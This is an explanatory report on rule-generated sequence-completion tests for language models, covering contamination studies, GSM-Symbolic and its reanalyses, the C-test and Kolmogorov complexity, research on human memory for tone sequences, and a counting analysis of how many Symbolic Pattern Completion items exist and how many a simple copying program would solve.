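# Rule-Generated Test Tasks for Language Models: Resisting Memorisation and Testing Abstraction

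## What rule-generated tasks are and why they are used

Rule-generated tasks are tests in which a computer program, called a generator, writes the questions. Researchers give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. The generator's designer supplies rules and templates. A template is a fixed pattern with open slots, such as "alternate X and Y". The generator fills the slots, usually at random, and computes the correct answer from the same rule. A question together with its answer is called an item. More familiar tests use a fixed list of questions that people write or collect from exams and then publish. Both kinds of test are called benchmarks.

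The three items below are typical of the simplest generators. The model reads a sequence and has to write the next three symbols.

| Sequence | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DYDYDYDYDYDY | Alternation: two letters take turns | DYD |
| TOOTTOOT | Mirroring: TO, then TO backwards, and so on | TOO |
| 7036925814 | Modular increment: add 3 each time and keep only the last digit | 703 |

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses these kinds of rules in a test called Symbolic Pattern Completion.

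A generator lets a researcher test a model on newly created items without working out the answers by hand. The researcher can also set the difficulty. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how well neural networks learn symbol sequences, varies the number of different letters, up to 52, separately from how far the sequence can be compressed into a shorter description that regenerates it, such as "DY, six times". Because one template yields many versions of the same problem, the researcher can also see how much a score depends on the particular letters or numbers.

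The supply of new items is limited. Alternating two different capital letters gives 26 × 25 = 650 sequences of any given length. Repeatedly adding a fixed nonzero step modulo ten gives only 90, because there are ten starting digits and nine possible steps. Any large collection of web text will contain some of these sequences, such as HAHAHA and XOXOXO.

### Contamination, and why deleting copies does not cure it

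The main reason for using a generator is to guard against contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Developers gather much of that data from the web, where benchmarks are also published. A model trained on an item may answer it from memory, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new question.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of contamination by training small language models from scratch on web text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the test portion of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 the scores rose sharply to the maximum. They then reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or changed the numbers and kept the wording. Either change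 brought scores back to the level of models not trained on the test, which was close to zero. The largest model had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), too few to solve such problems without having memorised them. The experiment therefore isolates recall well, but it does not show what a larger model might carry over from a memorised problem to an altered one.

Developers try to remove test items from the training data, usually by searching it for strings that also occur in a test item, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 characters. This catches verbatim copies but misses reworded versions of the same problem.

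In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured soft contamination, the presence of semantic duplicates of test items in training data. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that shares the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, however different the wording. They studied Olmo 3, whose training data are public, using a 1% sample of the text from its main training phase and all the data from the later phases, about 260 gigabytes in total. A second model turned each passage into a vector, with similar passages having vectors that lie close together. For each test item, they retrieved the nearest passages and had a language model judge which were duplicates.

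At least one semantic duplicate appeared among the nearest passages for every item of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of programming-contest problems. The best single published filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters combined removed 10.87% of those and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. The definition of a duplicate is broad and includes training examples that pose a more general problem or supply the decisive idea. Some duplicates are also to be expected for exercises as ordinary as flattening a nested list. However, the search covered a small part of the main training text, and a manual check showed that the judge missed some duplicates, so the CodeForces figure is more likely too low than too high.

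The presence of duplicates in the training data does not prove that they affect scores, so the team also ran training experiments. They divided a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half without duplicates in the training set. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to new items of the same benchmark but not beyond it.

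The evidence for the second half of that description is weaker than for the first. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles before and after, so they are a poor test of transfer. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, semantic duplicates produced almost no gain, and one mixture of them lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On MBPP, they raised accuracy on the unseen half by about seven points, and accuracy on a different programming benchmark rose from 55% to 67%.

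In a last experiment, the team tried to copy natural conditions. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and they duplicated half of the MuSR items at that rate. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. The rate is realistic for a single item, but the team duplicated 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training set. One benchmark will rarely make up so much of a real training set.

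The finding supports the use of generators only in part. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that draw fresh items from a growing pool, since these are harder to duplicate. Yet by their definition all items from one template are semantic duplicates of each other, because a model that has learned to continue DYDY can also continue KMKM. New letters protect against recall of a particular string, but not against a model that has practised the template, or even the habits of one generator.

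### GSM-Symbolic and its aftermath

Templates can also vary questions that already exist. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates. They drew 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and reported lower scores across 25 models. They hypothesised that the models of the time were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

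That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all small by present standards, with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The numbers in the new versions were also larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in a similar range. This made the arithmetic harder and caused part of the drop. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for it, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models.

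Newer models lose little on these templates. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, measured a drop of 1.3 points for GPT-5 and 3.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. They point out that models can also memorise a published set of variants, since it is a fixed list. They therefore built a method that rewrites a problem's whole story while keeping its numbers and answer. When they applied it to GSM-Symbolic, GPT-5's score fell by 7.6 points. Some of that drop is due to selection, because the method discards many of the variants on which three reference models agree.

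In a separate 2024 test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a clause that was meant to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the test on GPT-4o and two newer models and again found a large drop. The original clauses were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 new clauses as truly irrelevant. Many of the others, such as a remark that the goods cost €12 each last month, gave a careful reader some reason to change the calculation. On the problems with the 117 irrelevant clauses, the drop was at most 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a set that small could hide a modest effect.

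The templates now run in Reasoning Gym, a library of task generators that draws new names and numbers for each item. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses this version.

### Four ways to a right answer

A model can arrive at DYD, TOO or 703 in at least four ways, and the answer looks the same each time.

A model can recall the item only if the sequence, or something very close to it, was in the training data. This is plausible for XOXOXO but much less so for a random string of forty letters.

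A model can copy from earlier in the prompt by finding a stretch that matches the end of the sequence and repeating what followed it. In DYDYDYDYDYDY, the final DY has occurred before and was followed by DYD. The same procedure solves TOOTTOOT, but it fails on 7036925814, where no digit occurs twice. Some designers test for copying deliberately. *CogScale* (2026), for example, includes a task in which the second half of a sequence duplicates the first, and the model has to predict the next symbol of the duplicate. Copying could be called a rule itself, since it works on symbols that a model has never seen in that order. However, a model can use it for both alternation and mirroring without having to distinguish between them.

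A model can use a shortcut, a feature of the items that gives the right answer without the ability the designer wants to measure. The three items in the table happen to have one, because each sequence stops at the end of a cycle. A model that repeats the first three symbols gets all three right, including the one with digits. If the last sequence had stopped two digits earlier, at 70369258, the correct answer would have been 147 and the shortcut would have failed.

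Alternatively, the model can find the rule and apply it. This is abstraction, which means finding a rule that does not depend on the particular symbols and using it on new ones. The rule for the digits, "start at 7, add 3, keep the last digit", also compresses the sequence, because the same few words can generate a thousand digits as easily as ten.

Recall is hard to distinguish from the other routes, even for text known to be in the training data. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that the Pythia family of models could reproduce word for word. Given the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a training passage, the model had to produce the next 32 exactly. They sorted the passages into three groups. Recitation covers text with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences. Reconstruction covers text that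 follows a simple template, either repeating ("Go Go Go") or incrementing, such as a list numbered in steps of one. Recollection covers all other passages.

Prashanth and colleagues argue that a model could reproduce a template passage perfectly without having stored it or even seen it. They did not test this on unseen text. Every passage in their collection came from the training data, and the argument rests on the form of the passages. The comparison of model sizes gives the argument some support. The share of recollection more than doubled between the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and the largest, with 12 billion, while reconstruction hardly grew. The smallest models had already learned to continue repeating and incrementing text almost as well as the largest.

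When text is regular, a verbatim match with the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised it. The bigger problem for test designers is that regular text is easy to continue. If a model with 70 million parameters can continue it, success on the simplest alternating and incrementing sequences cannot be strong evidence of abstraction.

### From a right answer to a claim about ability

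The usual case for rule-generated tests has two steps. New items rule out recall. A right answer on a new item then shows that the model found the rule and applied it. Chakraborty and colleagues reason in this way when they write that their tasks "avoid contamination by relying on procedurally generated templates" and treat success at Symbolic Pattern Completion as a sign of structural compression and pattern generalisation. (Elsewhere in the same paper they claim only to reduce the influence of memorised content, which is easier to defend.)

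The first step holds to the extent that the items are new, which needs checking when there are only 650 possible alternations. The second step does not account for copying and shortcuts, which also work on new items. A designer has to exclude them by other means, such as using sequences in which nothing repeats or which stop in the middle of a cycle.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they have to infer personality traits from questionnaire answers. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself. Users want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on one mathematics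 benchmark.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published benchmarks support such claims. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. While 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Omitting these later caused problems for GSM-Symbolic. The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample also covers benchmarks of every sort, and generated sequences are only a small part of it.

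Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it and a metric that scores the task. For the three sequences in the table, the phenomenon is abstraction, the task is to write three more symbols, and the metric is the designer's method of comparing the model's answer with the correct one. The task also requires a model to count to three and to leave out any explanation. A model that wrote DYDY would have found the pattern but might be marked wrong for writing four symbols. Bean and colleagues advise designers to test these other skills separately, so that a failure to count or to follow the format is not mistaken for a failure to find the rule.

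## The C-test and human memory: ranking sequences by the length of their rule

Designers of sequence tests need a way to tell how hard a rule is to find, and a reason to count only one continuation as correct. Algorithmic information theory provides one way to address both problems. It measures how regular a string of symbols is by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo used this theory to build the C-test, in which every letter series has a calculated difficulty. Psychologists have since used a similar measure to predict which sequences people find hard to remember.

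### Prediction and compression

A solver who keeps predicting the next symbol of a sequence better than chance must be using some regularity in the symbols already shown. That regularity also allows a shorter description of the sequence, such as "DY, six times". A sequence without any regularity has no description much shorter than itself, and its earlier symbols don't help predict the next one. This is the argument for treating sequence continuation as a test of compression. The argument applies to copying as well as abstraction, however, since many file-compression programs work by pointing back to an earlier matching stretch.

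The standard measure of how far a string can be compressed is its Kolmogorov complexity, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, define as follows:

K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) among all programs p that output x

Here x is the string and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. The complexity depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the values for the same string differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for a string of a million symbols, but it can be larger than the complexity of a series of seven letters.

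No computer program can calculate K for every string. To be sure of having the shortest program, one would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those will ever stop running. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids this problem by adding a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) among all programs p that output x

t(p) is the number of steps the program takes, and doubling it adds one bit to the total. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30, so a 26-bit program that needs only 8 steps is slightly better, with a total of 26 + 3 = 29.

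Kt is also a good measure of difficulty. Levin described a search method that runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. As Hernández-Orallo explains in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), this method finds a program p within about 2^ℓ(p) × t(p) steps, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p). Kt therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how long a searcher without hints would need to find the rule, and each additional bit doubles the search time.

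Ray Solomonoff applied short programs to prediction in the 1960s. His method gives every program p that reproduces the sequence so far a weight of 2^−ℓ(p), so each additional bit of program length halves the weight. For each possible next symbol, it then adds up the weights of the programs that output that symbol next. With enough data, the method will pick up any regularity that a program can express. Nobody can compute it exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute K, but it expresses the preference for simple explanations as a formula.

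Hernández-Orallo uses the series a, b, b, c, c as an example. The next letter is c if the rule is "write the nth letter n times", because the third letter should appear three times, and d if the rule is "write one a, then every letter twice". If the shortest programs for these rules take 20 and 21 bits respectively in some language, and no other rule matters, Solomonoff's method gives c a probability of two thirds and d one third. A gap of ten bits would make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of c, which is why a test designer needs items with a wide gap.

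### How the C-test works

The C stands for comprehension, which Hernández-Orallo defined as finding the predominant pattern in the evidence. According to *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), which reuses some of the C-test's series, he made the series by listing the programs of a small special-purpose language, running each one to obtain a letter series, and keeping only the series that passed a filter.

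A series passes the filter if no program of similar length fits the letters shown but continues them differently. Hernández-Orallo calls such a series unquestionable. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules of about equal length fit it but continue it differently. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program that fits it continues with b.

Kt measured the difficulty of each series. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes this difficulty as basically the number of instructions in the shortest program. The test used difficulties from 7 to 14, because series below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard even for the designers. The table shows three examples from *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), with the apparent rule added for each.

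| Difficulty | Series | Next letter | Apparent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | Move forward three letters each time |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | Two interleaved series: a, z, y, x runs backwards and a, c, e, g forwards by two |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | Groups of four, each one letter further on: dbcc, ecdd |

The last series, as printed, fits its rule only from the third letter on. With a second b after the first, it would divide neatly into cabb, dbcc and ecdd, so the printed version may be missing a letter.

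Copying solves none of the three series. In the first two, the final letter has not occurred before, so there is no earlier match to copy from. In the third, the final letter, d, has occurred once before, but it was followed by b, which is the wrong answer here. In this respect, solving these series is better evidence of rule-finding than solving DYDYDY.

To compute the score, the examiner takes the share of series that the subject continued correctly at each difficulty h, multiplies it by h^e, and adds up the results. All levels count equally when e = 0, and harder levels count for more when e is larger.

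Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people in the late 1990s. They did worse on series with a higher calculated difficulty, and their scores correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, called the results "intuitively reasonable" and knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. They mainly criticised the test for being passive, because the subject watches a sequence and never has to act in a way that changes what comes next.

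The human results are weaker support for Kt than they first appear. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge "the limitations of an amateur experimentation procedure" and point out that many difficult tasks correlate with IQ. Harder series are also longer, since a more complicated rule takes more letters to establish. The three examples have 4, 7 and 10 letters. People might have struggled with the longer series simply because they had more to keep in mind.

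### Infinitely many continuations

A familiar objection to sequence questions is that any finite sequence fits infinitely many rules. After a, d, g, j, the next letter could be b, under the rule "move forward three letters three times, then write b", so someone who answers b has not made a logical mistake.

The filter relies on the fact that a rule with an exception takes longer to write down than the same rule without one. Hernández-Orallo makes this precise in C-test ONE, a 2026 successor to the original test, in which the rules are English phrases and a language model replaces the programming language. The filter compares the shortest rule with all rivals up to a certain margin longer, where the margin is the length of the shortest exception clause. The series passes if all these rules produce the same next terms. A bare list of the letters could continue in any way, so a series can pass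 only if its rule is shorter than the list by at least the margin. Every unquestionable series is therefore compressible. A designer can often fix a series that fails by showing more of it. For example, a sixth letter would decide between the two rules for a, b, b, c, c.

The filter removes ambiguity only for solvers who already prefer short rules. It selects series on which all solvers who share that preference and describe rules in the same language will agree, but it does not show that the preference is correct.

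The agreement also covers only the answer. The series TOOTTOOT from the previous section fits both "write TO, then TO backwards, and so on" and "repeat TOOT". Both rules continue the series with TOO, so having two rules does not count against the item. A right answer shows that the solver used some rule that fits, but not which one. This is one reason some later tests require solvers to give the program itself.

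The choice of language is the more serious difficulty. The letters q, w, e, r, t look irregular in a language whose basic operation is "next letter of the alphabet", but a language with a command for keyboard layout gives them a very short rule, under which the next letter is y. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that this choice and the existence of rival rules are the two sources of subjectivity in the C-test, and that the test's constraints minimised both problems without completely solving them.

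In C-test ONE, the number of series that pass the filter depends on which language model is used as the reference. Hernández-Orallo tried three. Of the 107 initially valid series, 71 passed with Qwen3-14B, 76 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 80 with Phi-4-reasoning. The filter also depends on finding the rivals. A designer can list all the short programs in a very small programming language, but in C-test ONE another language model proposes the rival phrases, and any ambiguity it overlooks stays in the test.

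### A short program with an average IQ

A C-test series is new, has one defensible answer and resists copying, but it can still fail to measure general ability, as a student project soon showed.

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, presented a Perl program of about 960 lines. It looks for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the type of question. For a number series, it then checks a few standard possibilities, including a constant difference, a constant ratio, powers and the Fibonacci series (in which each number is the sum of the previous two). For questions about missing parts of words, it searches a word list.

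The program averaged 96.27 across twelve IQ tests, where the average for people is about 100. It scored between 59 and 112.5, and did best on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern recognition. The average overstates its ability in some ways. Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions in a format that the program could read. They had not programmed it to handle several common types of question, such as number grids, directions and pictures, and for these they gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average. Even so, the program came close to the human average, and it took an undergraduate a quarter of a semester's work to write.

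Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later reported that the program could also score slightly better than people on the C-test, and that it solved some series of high difficulty. They wrote that the research plan behind the C-test "was hit by a fatal torpedo", and concluded that neither IQ tests nor the C-test is suitable for machines. IQ tests work for people because the examiner can assume a great deal about the people taking them, including that they are more than a set of procedures for answering IQ questions. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out in 2007 that a machine built from such procedures could earn a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

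The program could solve difficult series because Sanghi and Dowe had given it the likely rules in advance, so it had to search only a short list. Kt measures the search that a solver without hints would need in one particular language. The program in effect used a different language, in which "constant difference" is a single instruction. A language model trained on many number series may be in a similar position, although nobody wrote its rules by hand.

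Psychologists rely on the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and series completion is among the tests that best predict performance on the rest. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that these correlations describe a population, and that there is no natural population of machines. A programmer can easily write a program that solves the hard items and fails the easy ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore still want to calculate difficulty from theory, as the C-test does, rather than from the share of subjects who succeed. But even with difficulty calculated this way, a machine that solves hard series may be unable to do anything else.

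### What people find hard to remember

Researchers can at least test which description language fits human memory. If the mind stores sequences in compressed form, the right language should predict which ones are hard to remember. An old example is ABABABAB, which people remember easily even though the letter changes at every step, because the single word "alternating" describes it.

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, tested a language for describing sequences of two tones, A and B. Its two basic instructions are "stay on the same tone" and "switch to the other". A formula can repeat an instruction any number of times and nest one repetition inside another. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the formula's complexity, and a repetition adds the number of digits in its count, so "eight times" adds no more than "twice". The complexity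 of a sequence is the lowest complexity of any formula that produces it. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have the same complexity, although the second is twice as long.

Participants heard the same sequence repeatedly and had to detect an occasional wrong tone. Planton and colleagues combined speed and errors into a single score in milliseconds, with higher scores for worse performance. Listeners also learn how often one tone follows another, so a rare transition stands out even to someone who has not grasped the pattern. To separate this effect from that of the formula, the analysis included a measure of how surprising each wrong tone was given the transition frequencies.

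The first experiment used ten sequences of 16 tones, far more than people can usually remember individually. Complexity correlated at 0.94 with participants' ratings of the sequences' complexity and at 0.98 with their performance, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Participants noticed only 41% of the wrong tones in the most complex sequences. The effect of complexity declined steadily in further experiments with shorter sequences. The table shows how much each additional unit of complexity worsened performance, after allowing for surprise.

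| Tones in the sequence | Number of sequences | Added milliseconds per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 52.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 35 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 1.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The result for six tones excludes AAAAAA, which was so easy that it would have produced a significant effect by itself. The decline fits the theory, because a person can remember six tones as they are and has little reason to compress them. In a fifth experiment, participants received sequences of eight items both as sounds and as pictures. Complexity predicted performance for both, which suggests that the effect does not depend on hearing.

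Planton and colleagues then compared their measure with six others. These included the number and length of runs of the same tone, the unpredictability of neighbouring pairs, and Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new stretches that a common compression method finds as it scans the sequence. Their measure predicted performance better than any of the six, whether or not the analysis included surprise.

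The complexity measure was less accurate for sequences of 12 tones, where the correlations fell to just over 0.6, and one sequence, ABBAABABBAAB, was clearly harder than predicted. The simplest formula for its first half, ABBAAB, divides it into AB, BA and AB, which splits the double B and the double A that listeners probably hear as units. When the team allowed only formulas that keep such runs together, the complexity of ABBAAB rose from 5 to 9, and the revised measure outperformed the original across all the experiments. The team had based the revision partly on the same data, so this improvement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new sequences would be.

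ABBAAB has the same form as the first six letters of TOOTTOOT. The generator's rule may be "Write TO, then TO backwards", but these results suggest that people do not naturally divide the sequence that way.

The follow-up *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (2023), by Al Roumi, Planton, Wang and Dehaene, again used sequences of 16 tones. As complexity increased, brain activity rose while participants listened to a sequence they had learned, and the response to a wrong tone weakened. Both results would be expected if people predict complex sequences less well. The regions involved overlapped much more with those active in mental arithmetic than with those for language. This is consistent with a compressed code, but harder sequences also demand more effort, which could partly explain the overlap with arithmetic.

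### From people to language models

The human results depend on limited memory. Complexity mattered only when a sequence was too long to remember tone by tone. A language model that continues a sequence of 16 letters has all 16 in its prompt. It does not have the same need to compress them, so there is no reason to expect the order of difficulty to be the same as for people.

Copying could upset the order completely. People find the most irregular of the 16-tone sequences hard to learn even after many repetitions. But if it is written out twice as letters and begun a third time, a model that copies can continue it as easily as ABAB. Counting could have the opposite effect, making a sequence with a short formula hard for a model. The formula for eight As followed by eight Bs is short because a count of eight takes one digit, but a model must count accurately to know when to switch.

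A model's training also affects which rules are short for it. The series "William I, William II, Henry I" is easy for anyone who knows the monarchs of England, and its rule can be stated in a few words. In the small programming language of the original C-test, the same rule would have to spell out the whole list. Hernández-Orallo treats this dependence on prior knowledge as an advantage and builds C-test ONE around it. The test scores a rule by how improbable its wording is under the reference model, given the start of the series. As in Kt, it then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to work out the continuation.

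With Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 series passed all the checks. Twelve other models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6-sol, had three attempts at each series and had to give the next five terms correctly. The models' success fell as the calculated complexity rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). For ten of the twelve models individually, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.75. It was weaker for the two smallest, which failed almost every series.

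The length of a rule can therefore predict difficulty for language models, at least when it is measured with another language model. It is less clear how much of the prediction comes from the rule, because the improbability of the series shown, measured without any rule, already gives a correlation of −0.68. Some of the effect may be due to unfamiliar text. Models failed most often on series that required many operations and little general knowledge, which are the most similar to the letter series of the original C-test.

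## Symbolic Pattern Completion: how the sequences are built and scored

The series in the C-test came from a search through the short programs of a small language. Symbolic Pattern Completion, the source of the DYDYDYDYDYDY example, instead starts with five rules that Chakraborty and colleagues chose. A generator picks one rule and fills it with random symbols. No step calculates an item's difficulty or checks for rival rules. This makes the test easy to build and lets a reader work out on paper how many items are possible and which ones a very simple program would solve.

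### The five rules and the generator

The generator makes an item in five steps:

1. Choose a rule: periodic repetition, alternation, mirroring, brackets or modular increment.
2. Draw the symbols that the rule needs, such as two letters for an alternation.
3. Choose a length L between 8 and 24, and a continuation length k of 2, 3 or 4.
4. Apply the rule until there are L + k symbols.
5. Show the model the first L symbols and keep the last k as the correct answer.

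For DYDYDYDYDYDY, L is 12 and k is 3. The prompt instructs the model to write exactly the next three symbols, without spaces or explanations, and the correct answer is DYD. The released set has 100 items, with 17 to 23 for each rule.

The table gives a formula and an item for each rule. Positions are numbered from zero, so x₀ is the first symbol, and "i mod n" means the remainder when i is divided by n. The items for repetition and brackets are illustrations. The bracket formula assumes that a balanced block repeats.

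| Rule | Formula for the symbol at position i | Sequence shown | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic repetition | Symbol number (i mod n) of a block of n symbols | KRBKRBKRBK | RBK |
| Alternation | a if i is even, b if i is odd | DYDYDYDYDYDY | DYD |
| Mirroring | As for repetition, where the block is a string followed by its reverse | TOOTTOOT | TOO |
| Brackets | As for repetition, where every bracket that opens in the block also closes in it | ([])([])([ | ]) |
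| Modular increment | (a + s × i) mod 10, for a starting digit a and a step s | 7036925814 | 703 |

In the last row, a is 7 and s is 3. The digit at position 4, for example, is (7 + 12) mod 10 = 9. After ten digits the sequence returns to 7, so the answer is 703.

The rules have a lot in common. Alternation is periodic repetition with a block of two symbols, and mirroring is periodic repetition with a block that reads the same in both directions. The bracket rule restricts the block in a different way. The modular increment also eventually repeats a block of at most ten digits.

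Each prompt includes ten demonstrations, or solved examples in the same format, before the question. Chakraborty and colleagues draw them at random from the task file, whose 100 items also make up the test. Unless the code excludes the item being tested, about one item in ten will appear in its own prompt with its answer. The effect on the other items is milder but more widespread. There are about 20 items per rule, so ten random demonstrations include two of the relevant rule on average, and only about one draw in ten includes none. The model therefore usually doesn't have to work out what sort of regularity to look for, because the prompt already contains a solved example of the same rule.

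### How many items are possible

Chakraborty and colleagues describe their tasks as "constructed to avoid training data overlaps". How well a generator avoids overlap depends on how many different items its rules can produce. The counts below and the later calculations about copying and scoring are this report's own.

Each of the 650 alternations and 90 increments counted earlier can appear at 17 lengths and with three continuation lengths. These 51 combinations give 650 × 51 = 33,150 alternation items and 90 × 51 = 4,590 increment items.

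These totals overstate the variety, because most of the items are pieces of longer ones. The generator never produces more than 24 + 4 = 28 symbols. A single 28-symbol string that begins DYDY therefore contains all 51 versions of that alternation, with their answers. Adding one more symbol also covers the versions that begin with Y. A text of 325 of these 29-symbol strings, or 9,425 letters, would contain every possible alternation item and fit on a few printed pages.

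The increments take up even less space. Different starting digits often lead into the same cycle, as the table shows.

| Step | Digits before the sequence repeats | Different cycles | Digits needed to cover every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 10 | 4 | 148 |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 5 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 145 |

A text of 549 digits would contain every modular-increment item that the generator can make. Some of these sequences are also very familiar. Step 1 counts up, step 9 counts down, and step 5 alternates between two digits.

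A list that is short enough to memorise may still be missing from the training data. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark of generated reasoning problems, gives a formula for the chance of an overlap. If q is the probability that one training example matches an item in the test, the probability of at least one match among N independent examples is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

If all 650 alternations are equally likely, q is 1/650 for each. A training set with 3,000 random alternations then has about a 99% chance of including a given one.

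*BeyondBench* points out that duplicated and popular material usually makes overlap more likely than the uniform estimate suggests. This applies best to tests whose items resemble popular material, but a generator that draws letters at random mostly produces unpopular pairs. The web has a lot of HAHAHA and probably very little QZQZQZ, so many alternation items could be new to a model even though the full list is short. The claim of novelty is weakest for the increments. It is stronger for periodic repetition with longer blocks than for alternation, since there are 358,800 blocks of four different capital letters.

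A small supply of items also leads to repeats within the test. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced a generator of programming problems, uses a standard formula for the chance of at least one repeat. With M random draws from S equally likely possibilities, the chance is about 1 − exp(−M(M − 1)/(2S)). For 20 increments drawn from 90 combinations of start and step, it is about 88%. Two items with the same start and step may differ in length, but they test the same sequence.

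Drawing a fresh test set is of limited help for the same reason. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) calls the overlap between two independently generated versions of a benchmark the "collision rate". If both versions contain 20 random increments, about a fifth of the sequences in the second will also be in the first. For alternations, the overlap is about 3%.

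### What a copying program would solve

Suppose a program knows nothing about alphabets, mirrors, brackets or arithmetic. It looks for the sequence's shortest period, which is the smallest number p such that every symbol shown after the first p matches the symbol p places before it. It then continues the sequence by copying each new symbol from p places back. If no symbols repeat in this way, it gives no answer.

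For DYDYDYDYDYDY the program finds p = 2 and writes DYD. For TOOTTOOT it finds p = 4 and writes TOO. Its answer is always correct when the sequence contains its block at least twice, because any shorter period that fits that many symbols must also fit the whole sequence.

For a modular increment with step s, the sequence repeats after 10/gcd(s, 10) digits, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. An even step repeats after five digits, and the shortest test sequences have eight, so they always contain a repeat that the program can use. For step 5, the program needs only three digits. Steps 1, 3, 7 and 9 go through all ten digits before repeating, so the program fails on sequences of 8, 9 or 10 digits, such as 7036925814. It succeeds on sequences of 11 or more digits because the first digit has then recurred.

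| Rule | Shortest period | Does copying solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic repetition | Length of the block | Yes, for blocks of up to four symbols |
| Alternation | 2 | Yes |
| Mirroring | 4 for a string of two letters and its reverse | Yes |
| Brackets | Length of the block | Yes, for repeating blocks of up to four symbols |
| Modular increment | 10, 5 or 2 | Yes, except for steps 1, 3, 7 and 9 with at most 10 digits |

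If all steps and lengths are equally likely, the exceptions are 4 of the 9 steps at 3 of the 17 lengths, or 12 of 153 combinations, which is about 8% of the increments. In a test with 20 increments, the program would fail on one or two of the 100 items.

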